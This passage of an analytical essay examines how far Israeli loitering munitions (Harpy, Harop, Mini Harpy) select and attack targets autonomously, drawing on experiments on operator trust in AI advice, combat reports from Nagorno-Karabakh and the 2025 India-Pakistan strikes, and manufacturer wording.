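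Loitering increases the number of false alerts because the camera passes over the same vehicles repeatedly. If the software classifies each vehicle ten times and its errors are independent, it will misidentify almost 10 percent of the civilian vehicles at least once, producing about 48 false alerts alongside 5 real ones. In practice, errors are not fully independent, since a lorry that looks like a launcher on one pass will probably look like one on the next, so the number of false alerts would be between 5 and 48.

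Harpy largely avoids this problem because there are far fewer harmless objects that its software could mistake for targets. Hardly any civilians own a missile-guidance radar, whereas hundreds of civilian lorries may use a road.

The same problem appears wherever people search for rare things. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, a study of visual search, notes that small increases in the false-alarm rate can cause many more false alarms in radiology, baggage checks and military screening. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes naval searches of sonar images, in which operators may go through an entire data set without finding a threat.

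*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a driving study, reports that operators are likely to ignore a system that produces too many false alarms. In the valley, an operator who has just dismissed alerts for five timber lorries may also dismiss the alert for the launcher.

If the weapon attacks without approval, however, nobody can dismiss a false alert. If ten weapons each dived at one of these alerts, about five would hit civilian vehicles.

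### What IAI claims about recognition

IAI's current brochures and product pages for Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy do not use the phrase "automatic target recognition" or mention artificial intelligence. The closest wording and trade writers' interpretations of it follow.

| Weapon | IAI's own wording | Trade-press wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | "Searches, identifies, acquires, attacks" radar targets | Broadly the same |
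| Harop | "Locate and identify" targets; "detection, recognition, acquisition and attack" | Airforce Technology: can "automatically search, detect and accurately attack" |
| Mini Harpy | "Automatic search and engagement" | Egozi: "AI-driven autonomous detection and targeting" |

The claim that Harpy recognizes targets automatically is the easiest to accept, because no operator could identify them. However, the claim is about recognizing radar signals, not objects in an image.

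For Harop, the word "automatically" is Airforce Technology's addition, and IAI's own verbs could equally describe an operator at a screen.

The claim about artificial intelligence in Mini Harpy comes from Egozi's *AI-Powered Loitering Munition Systems Set New Standard for Battlefield Autonomy*. The article is mainly about another company, Rafael, and mentions Mini Harpy in one sentence alongside Rotem, a small IAI munition for individual soldiers. It quotes nobody from IAI and does not specify what the software detects. Egozi may have had a good source, but the sentence could also be a loose paraphrase of "automatic search and engagement".

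IAI comes closest to describing a recognition process in its sponsored Naval News text. A wide-area scan "spots an activity", and the camera then turns toward it "to identify and acquire the target". For Mini Harpy, the radar seeker could do the scanning and an operator could identify the target, but IAI does not specify either.

Public sources indicate that Harpy recognizes radar signals automatically, and Mini Harpy very probably does too. It is unknown whether software in Harop or Mini Harpy classifies vehicles on video. IAI does not mention camera-based recognition in these weapons, while its competitors eagerly advertise theirs. This is some evidence that the weapons lack it, but IAI may sell such software as an upgrade.

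### What other Israeli firms sell

Axon Vision, an Israeli software company, is much more explicit about automatic target recognition. In a statement published by Seapower (2025), it announced an order worth about 2 million shekels from "a leading loitering munitions manufacturer" for its EdgeUAV system. The company says the system can recognise targets automatically, track several objects at once, and segment images into regions such as road, building and vegetation. It planned to deliver the software by January 2026, with one licence per aircraft.

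Axon Vision did not name the buyer, so the order is not evidence about IAI's weapons. But it shows that a manufacturer can license recognition software and, according to Axon Vision, add it to existing sensors. A Harop built years ago could in principle receive such software without any visible change. The statement describes support "from initial detection to accurate target engagement" but does not specify whether a person approves the attack.

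Israel National News' *Israel's loitering munition waits to strike, now with a NATO connection* (2026) reports that UVision, another Israeli maker of loitering munitions, is also adding autonomy software from a specialist, the Estonian company LendurAI, for an undisclosed NATO country.

Rafael's SPICE 250 is a 113-kilogram glide bomb with a range of 100 kilometres. It is not a loitering munition, but it is a useful comparison because Rafael distinguishes two kinds of image processing that are often confused in brochures. Hughes writes in *Rafael enhances SPICE 250 with advanced automatic target recognition capability* that all SPICE weapons have "automatic target acquisition". Planners store a reference image of the target area before the mission, and the software compares it with the camera's picture during the approach. This lets the bomb find a chosen building even if GPS is jammed.

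Scene matching finds a place that a person has already selected, while recognition finds an object of a given type, which may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. Rafael was adding recognition and the detection of moving targets to SPICE 250, and one of its managers called the new software "two leaps beyond" the old. An error in scene matching sends the weapon to the wrong place, but recognition software can select the wrong truck even when the weapon reaches the right place.

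### Do operators trust the machine too much?

Bode and Watts's worry about nominal control is partly about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found some of both.

The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare*, points toward aversion to information from machines. The study, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July 2026, used a replica of a decision-support system from real military targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily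 when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine. The gap was widest when expected civilian harm was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

That is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But participants who distrusted the system may have rejected good targets along with bad ones, so the higher refusal rate does not show that they could tell which recommendations were wrong. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

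Kahn and colleagues measured errors directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds per picture to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from three features, such as the shape of its tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

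On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. The researchers estimated that the rates for trials with wrong advice were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. The cadet figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice. It is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 pictures × 44 percent ≈ 519), so it seems to include trials in which cadets already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

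Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But if a manufacturer exaggerates how well it has tested its software, well-trained operators may trust the software too much because they take such information seriously.

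Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, came closest to testing labels on a weapon's video. They showed each of 81 Australian officer cadets 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person carrying a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, approached friendly soldiers. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The cadets controlled a crosshair and decided whether to shoot. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on their decisions.

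The cadets knew that the labels could be wrong, and they could usually see the rifle or camera for themselves. An operator looking at an indistinct heat source from 3,000 metres may have little besides the label to rely on. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

Over-reliance appears more clearly when people cannot check the answer. In a 2024 experiment, Colin Holbrook and colleagues gave participants control of a simulated armed drone and briefly showed them images of allies and enemies. An AI adviser then agreed or disagreed with their identification. The advice was random, and participants had been told it might be wrong, according to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that following the advice still reduced their accuracy by about 20 percent,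 though they were less willing to reverse their identification of civilian allies than of enemies.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a non-military experiment. Participants worked on 122 difficult questions on which an AI model had low confidence. When the model's suggestion was wrong, they adopted it 61 percent of the time.

These rates come from very different tasks, but they show how much depends on the operator's ability to check. With five false alerts per search of the valley, operators who accepted 8 percent of them would approve a wrong attack about once every two or three searches. At 61 percent, they would approve about three per search.

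The design of the screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of risks from AI, cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A control panel that requires one click to approve and four to reject would encourage the same mistake.

None of these experiments tested an abort. Kahn and colleagues state that they could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gives no warning. An operator who watches a dive continue past a parked bus without aborting it makes that kind of error. A useful test would show trained operators realistic video of a dive, have a civilian appear when the munition is at different heights, and count how many attacks the operators stopped in time.

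## What combat use shows about who chose the targets

Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in 2016 and 2020, and India very probably used them against Pakistan in May 2025. Indian media also reported Harpy strikes that year. Armies that fire these weapons seldom explain how they operated them, so most of the evidence about who chose a target comes from the enemy, journalists or video.

### The bus in April 2016

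In early April 2016, Azerbaijani and Armenian forces fought for four days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan that Armenian separatists then held. On 4 April, a cameraman for the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL filmed a whining drone that dived behind the crest of a hill. A loud explosion followed (Peck, 2016). According to RFE/RL's *Nagorno-Karabakh Witnesses Debut Of 'Kamikaze Drone'*, military observers thought the drone was probably a Harop.

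The hill hides the impact, so the film does not show what the drone hit. Armenia's defence ministry said the drone struck a bus carrying volunteers to the front and killed seven people. Garibov (2016) writes in *Karabakh* that one of the wounded died later that month.

Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI study lists six targets that Azerbaijani Harops hit, including the bus, artillery, air defences and a military runway. It adds that Azerbaijan "reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode". Its only source is an article from 14 April 2016 on the website Azeri Defense. Garibov attributes the six "precise shots" to Azerbaijani sources without official confirmation, and his list has an assembly point of soldiers instead of the bus. The two sides may have been describing the same target.

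Azeri Defense could have learned the mode from a Harop crew or the ministry in Baku, or inferred it from IAI's marketing, which describes a man in the loop regardless of how a crew used the weapon on a particular day. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not say which. They also use "human-in-the-loop" loosely, so even an accurate report would not show that somebody approved each attack.

Armenia's own account of the mode came from its defence ministry's spokesman, Artsrun Hovhannisyan, who indicated in a Facebook post that Azerbaijani forces had piloted the Harop. The Washington Post cited local media reports of his statement in an article that the blog sarahgregor (2016) reposted. Hovhannisyan could not observe what happened inside the Azerbaijani control shelter. Armenian troops might have detected the datalink, but the article mentions no such evidence, and "piloted" may only have meant that the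 drone belonged to Azerbaijan.

The target is better evidence than either statement. A bus does not transmit like an air-defence radar, so an anti-radiation seeker could not have homed in on it. The weapon must have found it with a camera, and IAI does not claim that Harop can pick out vehicles on video without an operator. A person therefore very probably selected the bus or a vehicle near it. The same reasoning applies to the artillery and the runway.

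Bode and Watts discuss a claim that the seven volunteers were the first people killed by a "killer robot", which they find difficult to assess without details of the strike. Their caution about the quality of human control is justified, since nobody has published what the operator could see or how long the decision took. But the claim itself is unlikely because the target was a bus.

The reported strikes on air defences are harder to judge, because a radar does transmit. The Post wrote that, according to the manufacturer's website, Harop could either be remotely piloted or find targets autonomously from radar or radio emissions. If that paraphrase is accurate, IAI once advertised the radar mode that its officials and later brochures leave out. This is better evidence for the mode than the trade profiles that seem to copy one another. However, the Post did not quote the page, and a reporter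 comparing Harop with Harpy could easily have mixed up their descriptions. The standard Harop probably lacks this mode, but that is less certain for versions IAI sold before 2016.

### More footage in 2020

The war of September to November 2020 produced far more video. Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted videos of strikes on its website every day and showed them on big screens in Baku. But it is often impossible to tell which weapon made a particular strike, let alone who chose the target.

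Azerbaijan had bought three kinds of Israeli loitering munition. Bode and Watts, using SIPRI's arms-transfer data, give estimates of 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. They note that the open-source lists of destroyed Armenian equipment do not specify which munition hit each target. If Azerbaijan had fired the same proportion of each kind, Harops would have made about 22 percent of the strikes (50 of 230). The true share may be higher, since Harop seems to have played a prominent part, but a strike video that does not identify the munition is weak evidence of how Harops were operated.

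Early in the war, Azerbaijan seems to have used loitering munitions mainly against radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. In any later attack that used a Harop, an operator very probably chose the target, for the same reason as with the bus.

In an operation against Armenian air defences, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old Soviet An-2 biplanes, converted to remote control, toward the batteries as bait. When the Armenian crews tracked and engaged the biplanes, their radars revealed their positions, much as Syrian radars had in 1982. The analyst Joël Postma, quoted by Bode and Watts, writes that Harop then "picked up the radar signal" and dived into the target.

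If Postma is right, these Harops had radar receivers and may have attacked without an operator's approval. But the operation would also have worked with a camera-guided Harop. A listening post on the ground could have detected a radar tracking one of the biplanes and passed the radar's approximate position to the Harop crew. The operator could then have sent a weapon there, found the radar on video and ordered the attack. In either case, the Armenian crew would have seen a biplane and then a Harop.

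A video from October 2020 appears to show a Harop destroying a Tin Shield radar that belonged to an S-300 air-defence system. The video doesn't establish whether an operator or the weapon chose the target, because the strike could look the same in both cases. Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani presidential adviser, called the weapon very effective, but his comment doesn't indicate which mode was used. Bode and Watts suggest it may be that Harop is technically able to strike without human assessment, but that armies currently operate it with a human in the loop. They conclude that the quality of human control in the war is uncertain.

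### What a strike video can establish

Video from the weapon's own camera is more informative than film shot from the ground, because Harop destroys its camera on impact and must therefore have sent the pictures over the datalink first. Brooks, writing for a combat-footage website, shows an undated Harop strike in Karabakh from two viewpoints, one of them the weapon's. The target was reportedly an Armenian van covered in electronic-warfare equipment. If the footage is genuine, the datalink worked and someone could have watched the approach.

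Footage of the weapon diving at a van does not show whether anyone approved the attack. The operator may have found the van and selected it by hand, the software may have marked it and waited for the operator to confirm, or the weapon may have started the dive by itself while the operator watched. In all three cases, the footage would show the van growing larger as the aircraft dives. A box around the van could mark a person's choice or the software's.

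Editing also removes evidence of who chose the target. The decision to attack comes before the dive, so a clip that begins ten seconds before impact probably omits it. A longer clip might show the camera passing over several vehicles and returning to one, which would at least suggest that a person was comparing them.

A record of an aborted attack would be even more useful. If a Harop turned away just as a civilian car reached the target, the most likely explanation would be that an operator had called off the attack, since IAI does not advertise software that recognises such a danger. But a ministry publicising its successes has little reason to release one.

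Timing can sometimes rule out an operator having chosen the target. If the defenders' records show that a radar began transmitting at 12:00:00, and reliably timestamped video shows a weapon starting its dive at 12:00:01, hardly anyone could have received the alert, inspected the picture and approved the attack in that second. A delay of 30 seconds would not show whether an operator was involved, because an autonomous weapon might also need that long to get into position.

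### Harop or Harpy in May 2025?

Whether a person chose India's targets in May 2025 depends on which of the two weapons India used. A basic Harpy that hit a radar must have attacked without anyone's approval, whereas a Harop very probably had an operator who picked the target.

India struck sites in Pakistan after an attack on tourists at Pahalgam in April. On 8 May, Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said India had sent Harops over several Pakistani cities. According to the Indian news site The Wire, he first said Pakistan had neutralised 12 of them and later raised the figure to 29.

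Two hours after his briefing, India's defence ministry confirmed a new round of strikes. In its statement, the ministry listed the targets as "Air Defence Radars and systems at a number of locations in Pakistan" but did not name the weapon (Press Information Bureau, 2025). India also said it had neutralised an air-defence system at Lahore.

The closest thing to an official Indian comment on mode came six days later. *Operation SINDOOR* (2025), a Press Information Bureau background paper celebrating India's defence industry, describes loitering munitions as "each finding and destroying high-value targets". This wording is not enough to conclude that the munitions found the targets themselves, even though that is its literal meaning. IAI uses similar wording for Harop, whose operator chooses the targets, and the Indian paper names neither Harop nor Harpy.

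Indian media disagreed about which weapon was used over Lahore. A report from the news agency ANI, *India's Harpy Drones target enemy radar systems in Pakistan* (Nautiyal, 2025), named Harpy and described its ability to seek and strike radars autonomously. Asianet Newsable ran almost the same sentences with "Harop" in place of "Harpy", and so attributed an anti-radiation seeker to Harop. Both reports described autonomy as a capability of the product, not as an account of what happened in the attack.

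NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, wrote that Harpys had "likely" hit the radar at Lahore. Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, the Indian Air Force's director-general of operations, confirmed attacks on surveillance radar sites at Lahore and Gujranwala. As quoted in Daily Excelsior's *We Have The Capability To Target Every System At Pakistan’s Bases*, he did not mention a weapon or an operating mode.

The evidence that India used Harops is stronger because it comes from both sides. A press digest from DRDO (2025), India's defence research agency, reproduces an article in which unnamed official sources say that Harops attacked air defences in Karachi and Lahore. Pakistan also named the Harop and was collecting the wreckage. India could have used Harpys too, since Watts and Bode list the country as a user of both weapons, but the public evidence that it did comes mainly from the ANI report and outlets that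 may have relied on it.

### Clues from the Pakistani side

The Express Tribune's *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India* (2025) calls the aircraft "remotely-piloted". The description fits Harop, but newspapers use the phrase for almost any military drone. The article does not explain how anyone established that a pilot was in control.

Pakistan's military also said it brought down the Harops with a combination of jamming and gunfire, but it did not specify which signals it jammed. If jamming the datalink stopped the attacks, that would be decent evidence that the weapons needed an operator. Interference with satellite navigation could also have sent a weapon off course, despite IAI's claim that Harop is immune to it.

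Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, explained the flights differently. According to Arab News' *Pakistan says India sending drones to detect location of weapons system* (2025), he told parliament that India had sent the drones to locate Pakistan's air defences, and that Pakistani forces had therefore held their fire at first to avoid revealing their positions.

Quwa, a Pakistani defence website, reports a similar claim from an anonymous, purported military source. India reportedly fitted some Harops with receivers that recorded radar emissions and sent the data back to India. People there could then have chosen targets for later strikes. If the claim is true, a Harop can carry a radar receiver without using it to select a target and dive.

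The casualties are weak evidence of who chose the targets. Overt Defense's *Pakistan Claims Shootdowns Of 25 Indian Drones* (2025) reports Chaudhry's statement that one Harop injured four soldiers and partly damaged a military site near Lahore, while another killed a civilian and injured a second person at Miano. An operator may have misidentified something at Miano, but a Harop knocked off course by gunfire or jamming can also crash with its warhead in a place that neither a person nor software selected.

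### What investigators could learn from wreckage

Wreckage can at least help to identify the weapon. A camera turret points to Harop and a radar seeker to Harpy. The rest of the airframe is less helpful, because Harpy NG uses the same one as Harop. Investigators therefore need the nose, but it is often the first part to hit the target and may be destroyed.

The best-preserved wrecks tend to come from weapons that failed, so even if every aircraft Pakistan recovered was a Harop, the weapon that hit the Lahore radar could have been a Harpy that left only fragments.

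If a complete wreck has no datalink radio, nobody could have approved the attack after launch. Finding a radio is less conclusive, because somebody could have approved the attack but the weapon may still have acted by itself. A memory chip might contain the mode setting and the search area, though the manufacturer has good reason to encrypt both.

### Has Harpy attacked on its own in combat?

In its October 2025 brochure for Harpy, IAI advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but does not name a war, customer or target, or define success. A Harpy that kept an enemy radar switched off for two hours and then crashed without attacking anything could reasonably count as a success.

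The brochure also claims over 40 years of "field operational experience". This figure cannot be a record of Harpy's own service, because more than 40 years before October 2025 means before October 1985, and IAI finished developing Harpy only around 1994. The company may be counting earlier drones or years of development.

In 2023, Bode and Watts wrote, citing the Red Cross's 2021 position paper, that it remained unclear whether systems such as Harpy had been fielded in an autonomous mode. Several armies own Harpy, and the basic version has no other mode, so they have fielded it in an autonomous mode if "fielded" means having the weapon ready for use. The doubt makes more sense if it concerns actual attacks, or Harpys with an added datalink whose operators might assign each one a target.

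The ANI report from May 2025 could be the missing example of a Harpy selecting a target in combat. If a standard Harpy destroyed the radar at Lahore, its software matched the signal and started the dive. But India has not publicly confirmed that it used Harpy there, and the near-identical report about Harop makes the identification less reliable, so the ANI report still needs confirmation.

Even confirmation that a Harpy hit the Lahore radar would not show whether people had chosen that target. If Indian planners knew where the radar was and drew the search area tightly around it, they had arguably chosen the target before launch. But the Harpy could also have found the radar while searching the whole district, and the crater would look the same in either case.

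### Records that would settle it

The armies that fired these weapons may still have much better evidence than they have published. The table describes what each kind of record could establish, if the army kept it.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mission file | The search area, permitted targets and mode at launch | Whether an operator changed the mode in flight |
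| Weapon and datalink log | When the weapon detected a target, received a command and began its dive | Whether the operator understood the picture |
| Control-station recording | What the operator saw and pressed, and how long the decision took | What orders the operator had |
| Rules of engagement | Whether commanders allowed attacks without approval | Whether a crew made one |

A few lines of a log could be enough to establish whether a person approved an attack. If the log records a radar match at 10:14:02, an operator's approval at 10:14:40 and the start of the dive at 10:14:41, a person approved it. If the dive instead began at 10:14:03 and the log contains no earlier approval, the weapon attacked by itself.

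The control-station recording would also help answer Bode and Watts's question about the quality of control. An operator who spent those 38 seconds searching the area around the radar exercised more judgement than one who was watching another screen and then clicked, but the log would be identical in both cases.

Rules of engagement are orders that determine when soldiers may use force. Watts and Bode warn that they do not know these rules for the weapons in their catalogue, so they cannot tell whether armies have put a weapon's possible features into service. A rule that every Harop attack needs an operator's approval would be good evidence of normal practice, but a crew could break it, or a commander could suspend it under severe jamming.

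Governments have understandable reasons to keep these records secret, since a full log could reveal which frequencies a seeker recognises or how far a datalink reaches. But India could publish the type of weapon used in the Lahore strike, and when the target was detected, the attack was approved and the weapon dived, without revealing either.

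## How far the makers' claims match what the weapons decide

Logs from the armies that fired these weapons aren't available, so the best check on IAI's wording is what each weapon is designed to do at each step. The table shows this and grades how well each point is documented. "Good" means IAI states the point plainly or well-placed accounts agree on it, "fair" means it depends on a single account or a short inference, and "poor" means nobody has published an answer. The Harpy column covers the basic version.

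| Engagement step | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the area and time | People (good) | People (good) | People (fair) |
| Define the target type | People, through the emitter library (good, though the entries are secret) | Operator, under orders (fair) | People (fair) |
| Search | Weapon (good) | Operator directs the camera while the weapon flies (good) | Weapon with the radar seeker, probably an operator with the camera (fair) |
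| Detect and classify | Weapon (good) | Operator, with an unknown amount of software help (poor) | Weapon for radar signals (fair); unknown for camera images (poor) |
| Select one target | Weapon (good, except for its ranking rules) | Operator (good for the standard version) | Weapon or operator, depending on the mode (fair) |
| Decide to attack | Weapon (good) | Operator (good) | Weapon or operator (good that both modes exist, fair on which targets each covers) |
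| Track and dive | Weapon (good) | Weapon (good) | Weapon (good) |
| Abort | Weapon, only if the signal stops (good) | Operator (good that the command exists, poor on its limits) | Operator, apparently in both modes (fair, and poor on its limits) |

Most of the "good" grades rely on information from IAI, directly or through journalists it briefed. A "good" grade means the account is clear and consistent, even if no outsider has tested it. Harop and Mini Harpy have their lowest grades for detection and classification. This is a problem for buyers, because software could take over this step completely while IAI still advertised a man in the loop.

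In its 2017 study, SIPRI says that crews of air-defence systems have one or several "decision leverage points", at which an operator can influence an attack. This term is more precise than "in the loop". After launch, a Harop operator has at least four such points: sending the weapon to a target area, selecting a target, ordering the attack and aborting it. A basic Harpy crew has none. A Mini Harpy crew probably has four when the weapon attacks by camera, but only the option to abort when it attacks a radar autonomously.

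### How outsiders classify the weapons

SIPRI identified only four operational loitering weapons that could find, track and attack targets unaided after launch. All were Israeli: Harpy, Harpy NG, Harop and the Orbiter 1K, a smaller munition from another manufacturer. The count depends on SIPRI's rules, which excluded weapons that loiter for 30 minutes or less, such as the Switchblade, and sorted the rest by what they can do rather than how armies use them.

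A weapon with an optional autonomous mode therefore falls into the same group as one with no operator. SIPRI also maps countries by whether their loitering munitions have "autonomous engagement", so a country that owns only Harops would count as having autonomous weapons even if its operators approved every attack. If Harop's disputed anti-radar mode does not exist, the list shrinks to three.

SIPRI's list also makes IAI look more unusual than it was. In a separate section on guided munitions, SIPRI describes Dual-Mode Brimstone, a British missile that searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles and rejects objects that do not match the stored signature. It has no human-in-the-loop mode, though a crew can choose to guide it with a laser. SIPRI writes that such missiles function very much like loitering weapons in this respect, but does not include them in its count of four.

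Watts and Bode grouped the 24 loitering munitions in their 2023 catalogue by target, with 3 against radars, 8 against armour and 13 against people. In each entry they describe autonomous attack, human control over targeting and autonomous flight separately, and they usually say who made each claim. For example, they attribute the description of Harpy as "fully autonomous" to IAI and don't present it as a finding.

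The catalogue's groupings can still be misleading. It puts Harop in the anti-radar group with Harpy, although it lists only cameras as Harop's sensors. It lists Mini Harpy as a variant of Harpy, so a single entry covers both Mini Harpy, which IAI sells with an operator mode, and Harpy, which has none.

Watts and Bode drew on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' statements, press reports, social media and existing weapons catalogues. They warn that these sources can be vague and even contradictory, partly because "autonomy" has meant different things to different actors.

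IAI advertises Mini Harpy as the only loitering munition with both a camera and an anti-radiation seeker. But Watts and Bode's catalogue lists both kinds of sensor on Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which its makers first displayed in 2017, two years before IAI announced Mini Harpy. IAI may mean something narrower by "dual seeker", or the Taiwanese reports may be wrong. Still, the discrepancy makes IAI's claim less certain, along with any argument about Harop's sensors that relies on it.

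### What "fully autonomous" overstates

Calling Harpy "fully autonomous" is accurate from the search to the dive. After launch, nobody classifies the radar, selects it as a target or approves the attack. The phrase is misleading mainly because it implies that the weapon exercises judgement.

In text that Palladyne AI reuses on its Harpy page, IAI writes that the weapon can "autonomously detect and strike high-value, emitting targets". The seeker can detect that a target is emitting but not that it is valuable, because planners assigned that value when they chose the library entries. In the same sentence, IAI says Harpy can "identify frequencies", which is much closer to what the seeker does.

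The word "fully" also obscures the role of the people who set the weapon's limits. If a Harpy hits a friendly radar because someone loaded the wrong library entry, the seeker may have worked perfectly. Investigators would need to start with the mission file and find out who chose the area, the signals and the launch time. A commander who said the weapon was fully autonomous would be describing how the attack happened without explaining the mistake.

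A more exact brochure line would be, "After launch, Harpy attacks radars of types the user has listed, inside an area the user has set, without operator approval." This is less impressive than "fully autonomous" but far more useful to a military lawyer. It also makes clear that Harpy is not a human-in-the-loop weapon, even though the user limits its targets and area.

### What "man in the loop" leaves out

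The term "man in the loop" is accurate in that a person must approve the attack, but it does not cover what happened before that person looked at the screen.

Suppose recognition software on a camera-guided weapon examines 505 vehicles and shows the operator ten. It may also enlarge each of the ten, draw a box around it and label it "launcher". The operator decides on those ten and can reject any of them, but cannot choose any of the other 495, which the software has already ruled out and nobody will review.

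Bode and Watts argue that human control may be nominal. As sensors and software do more of the targeting, the operator moves from choosing targets to checking targets the machine has selected, often with little time and little knowledge of how it selected them. The operator must still approve the attack, but may exercise hardly any judgement in doing so.

The argument is strongest where the software frames the picture. Filtering out a vehicle usually protects whoever is inside it, so a filtering error mostly means that the attacker misses a launcher. A framing error can kill people, because if the software zooms in until a truck fills the screen, the operator may see the truck clearly but not the bus behind it. A buyer should ask what the operator sees around a proposed target, and whether the operator can zoom out without losing it.

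Operators can also make mistakes when a system gives them correct information. SIPRI recounts how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system reportedly detected the airliner accurately and showed that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. Under stress, the crew mistook it for a combat aircraft descending to attack. SIPRI concludes that human supervision does not guarantee reliable use, especially if the display is too complicated for an operator in a hurry.

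It is unclear how far this applies to Harop. If the operator picks targets from the video unaided, the "man in the loop" makes the central decision. If Harop has software that proposes targets, the phrase would still be true, but the operator would have a much smaller part in the decision.

### Compared with artillery and cruise missiles

The best reply to Bode and Watts is that many ordinary weapons give their users less information than a Harop does. A cruise missile flying at 880 km/h takes more than an hour to cover 1,000 kilometres, and its planners may have chosen the target from pictures taken the day before. An artillery crew usually fires at coordinates and never sees what is there. A Harop operator can watch the target until the attack order and, if the link holds, for most of the dive.

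If a family arrives at a house containing a command post half an hour before an attack, a cruise missile already on its way will hit the house unless the missile has a datalink and somebody is watching the house. A Harop operator may see the family arrive and can wait. Even ten seconds of video could do more to protect the family than a careful planning meeting the previous afternoon. It would therefore be odd to accept the cruise missile but call the Harop operator's control nominal.

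The comparison with artillery has limits. Artillery crews may also have a "man in the loop", since they often rely on a forward observer or a drone that can see the target. The comparison also concerns how recent the information is, whereas Bode and Watts worry about how the operator uses it. Fresh video does not help much if the operator has already accepted a label that wrongly identifies a lorry as a launcher. An army might also attack in places where it would never fire artillery, because it trusts the operator to see civilians. Attacks near homes could then become more frequent, even if each one was safer than a shell.

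Still, the reply refutes the broad claim that a few seconds of human control are worthless. It also distinguishes Harop from Harpy, whose crew has neither recent video nor a chance to intervene. Based on the public evidence, the operator of a standard Harop probably has substantial control when the link works and there is time to look. Whether the operator had that control in a particular attack depends on the crew, what the screen showed and the orders.

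### Two descriptions of Harop

In a joint announcement with IAI on 8 June 2026, Palladyne AI said it had exclusive rights to produce and market Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy in the United States. IAI will provide engineering support and key subsystems. The licence is a useful test of IAI's wording because the companies had to describe the weapons to a new customer.

The announcement describes both Harpy and Harop as "designed for autonomous operation, searching for and engaging hostile targets across the battlefield". It mentions no operator for either weapon. The next day, The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up* shortened this to autonomous search and engagement. However, Palladyne AI's web page comparing the three weapons includes "MITL" (man in the loop) in Harop's guidance.

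| Source | Wording about Harop | Who attacks, on a plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| IAI, October 2025 brochure | "Autonomous platform operation"; "Man-in-the-loop attack" | An operator |
| Palladyne AI and IAI, 8 June 2026 announcement | "Designed for autonomous operation, searching for and engaging hostile targets" | The weapon |
| The Jerusalem Post, 9 June 2026 | "Designed for autonomous search and engagement" | The weapon |
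| IAI text on Palladyne AI's Harop page, undated | "Human-in-the-loop mission control" | Probably an operator |
| Palladyne AI, undated comparison page | "EO/IR + MITL"; "Autonomous collaborative strike" | Unclear |

The brochure and the announcement differ by very few words. The brochure's "autonomous platform operation" covers only the flight. The announcement omits "platform" and adds "searching for and engaging", so its phrase covers the attack as well. Whoever wrote the announcement may have shortened IAI's phrase, or taken a sentence that was true of Harpy and added Harop to it.

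The announcement probably does not reveal an autonomous attack mode that IAI had kept out of its brochure. Under the heading "Human Control", Palladyne AI's product page repeats IAI's statement that an operator supervises Harop and can abort. The companies would hardly print that if it were untrue of the weapon on sale. But IAI shares responsibility for the announcement's wording, since it was a party to the announcement and supplied a press contact.

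In the overview, highlights and benefits on its current Harop page, IAI repeats the brochure's description of the weapon but leaves out the paragraph about human-in-the-loop mission control and does not mention an operator. The American licensee's page is now clearer about human control than IAI's.

The announcement also omits both modes of Mini Harpy, the one weapon for which IAI offers a choice between full autonomy and a man in the loop. It is right about Harpy but very probably wrong about Harop. An American officer who relied on it might expect Harop to keep searching for targets after an enemy jammed the datalink, but the standard Harop would very probably be unable to select one.

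### What SwarmOS would add

Palladyne AI wants to add its SwarmOS software to the Israeli weapons. Its chief executive, Ben Wolff, says in Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* that the software would let the weapons share sensor data with each other and with other aircraft, ground vehicles and control consoles. He says it can run on their existing hardware and needs only some straightforward software engineering.

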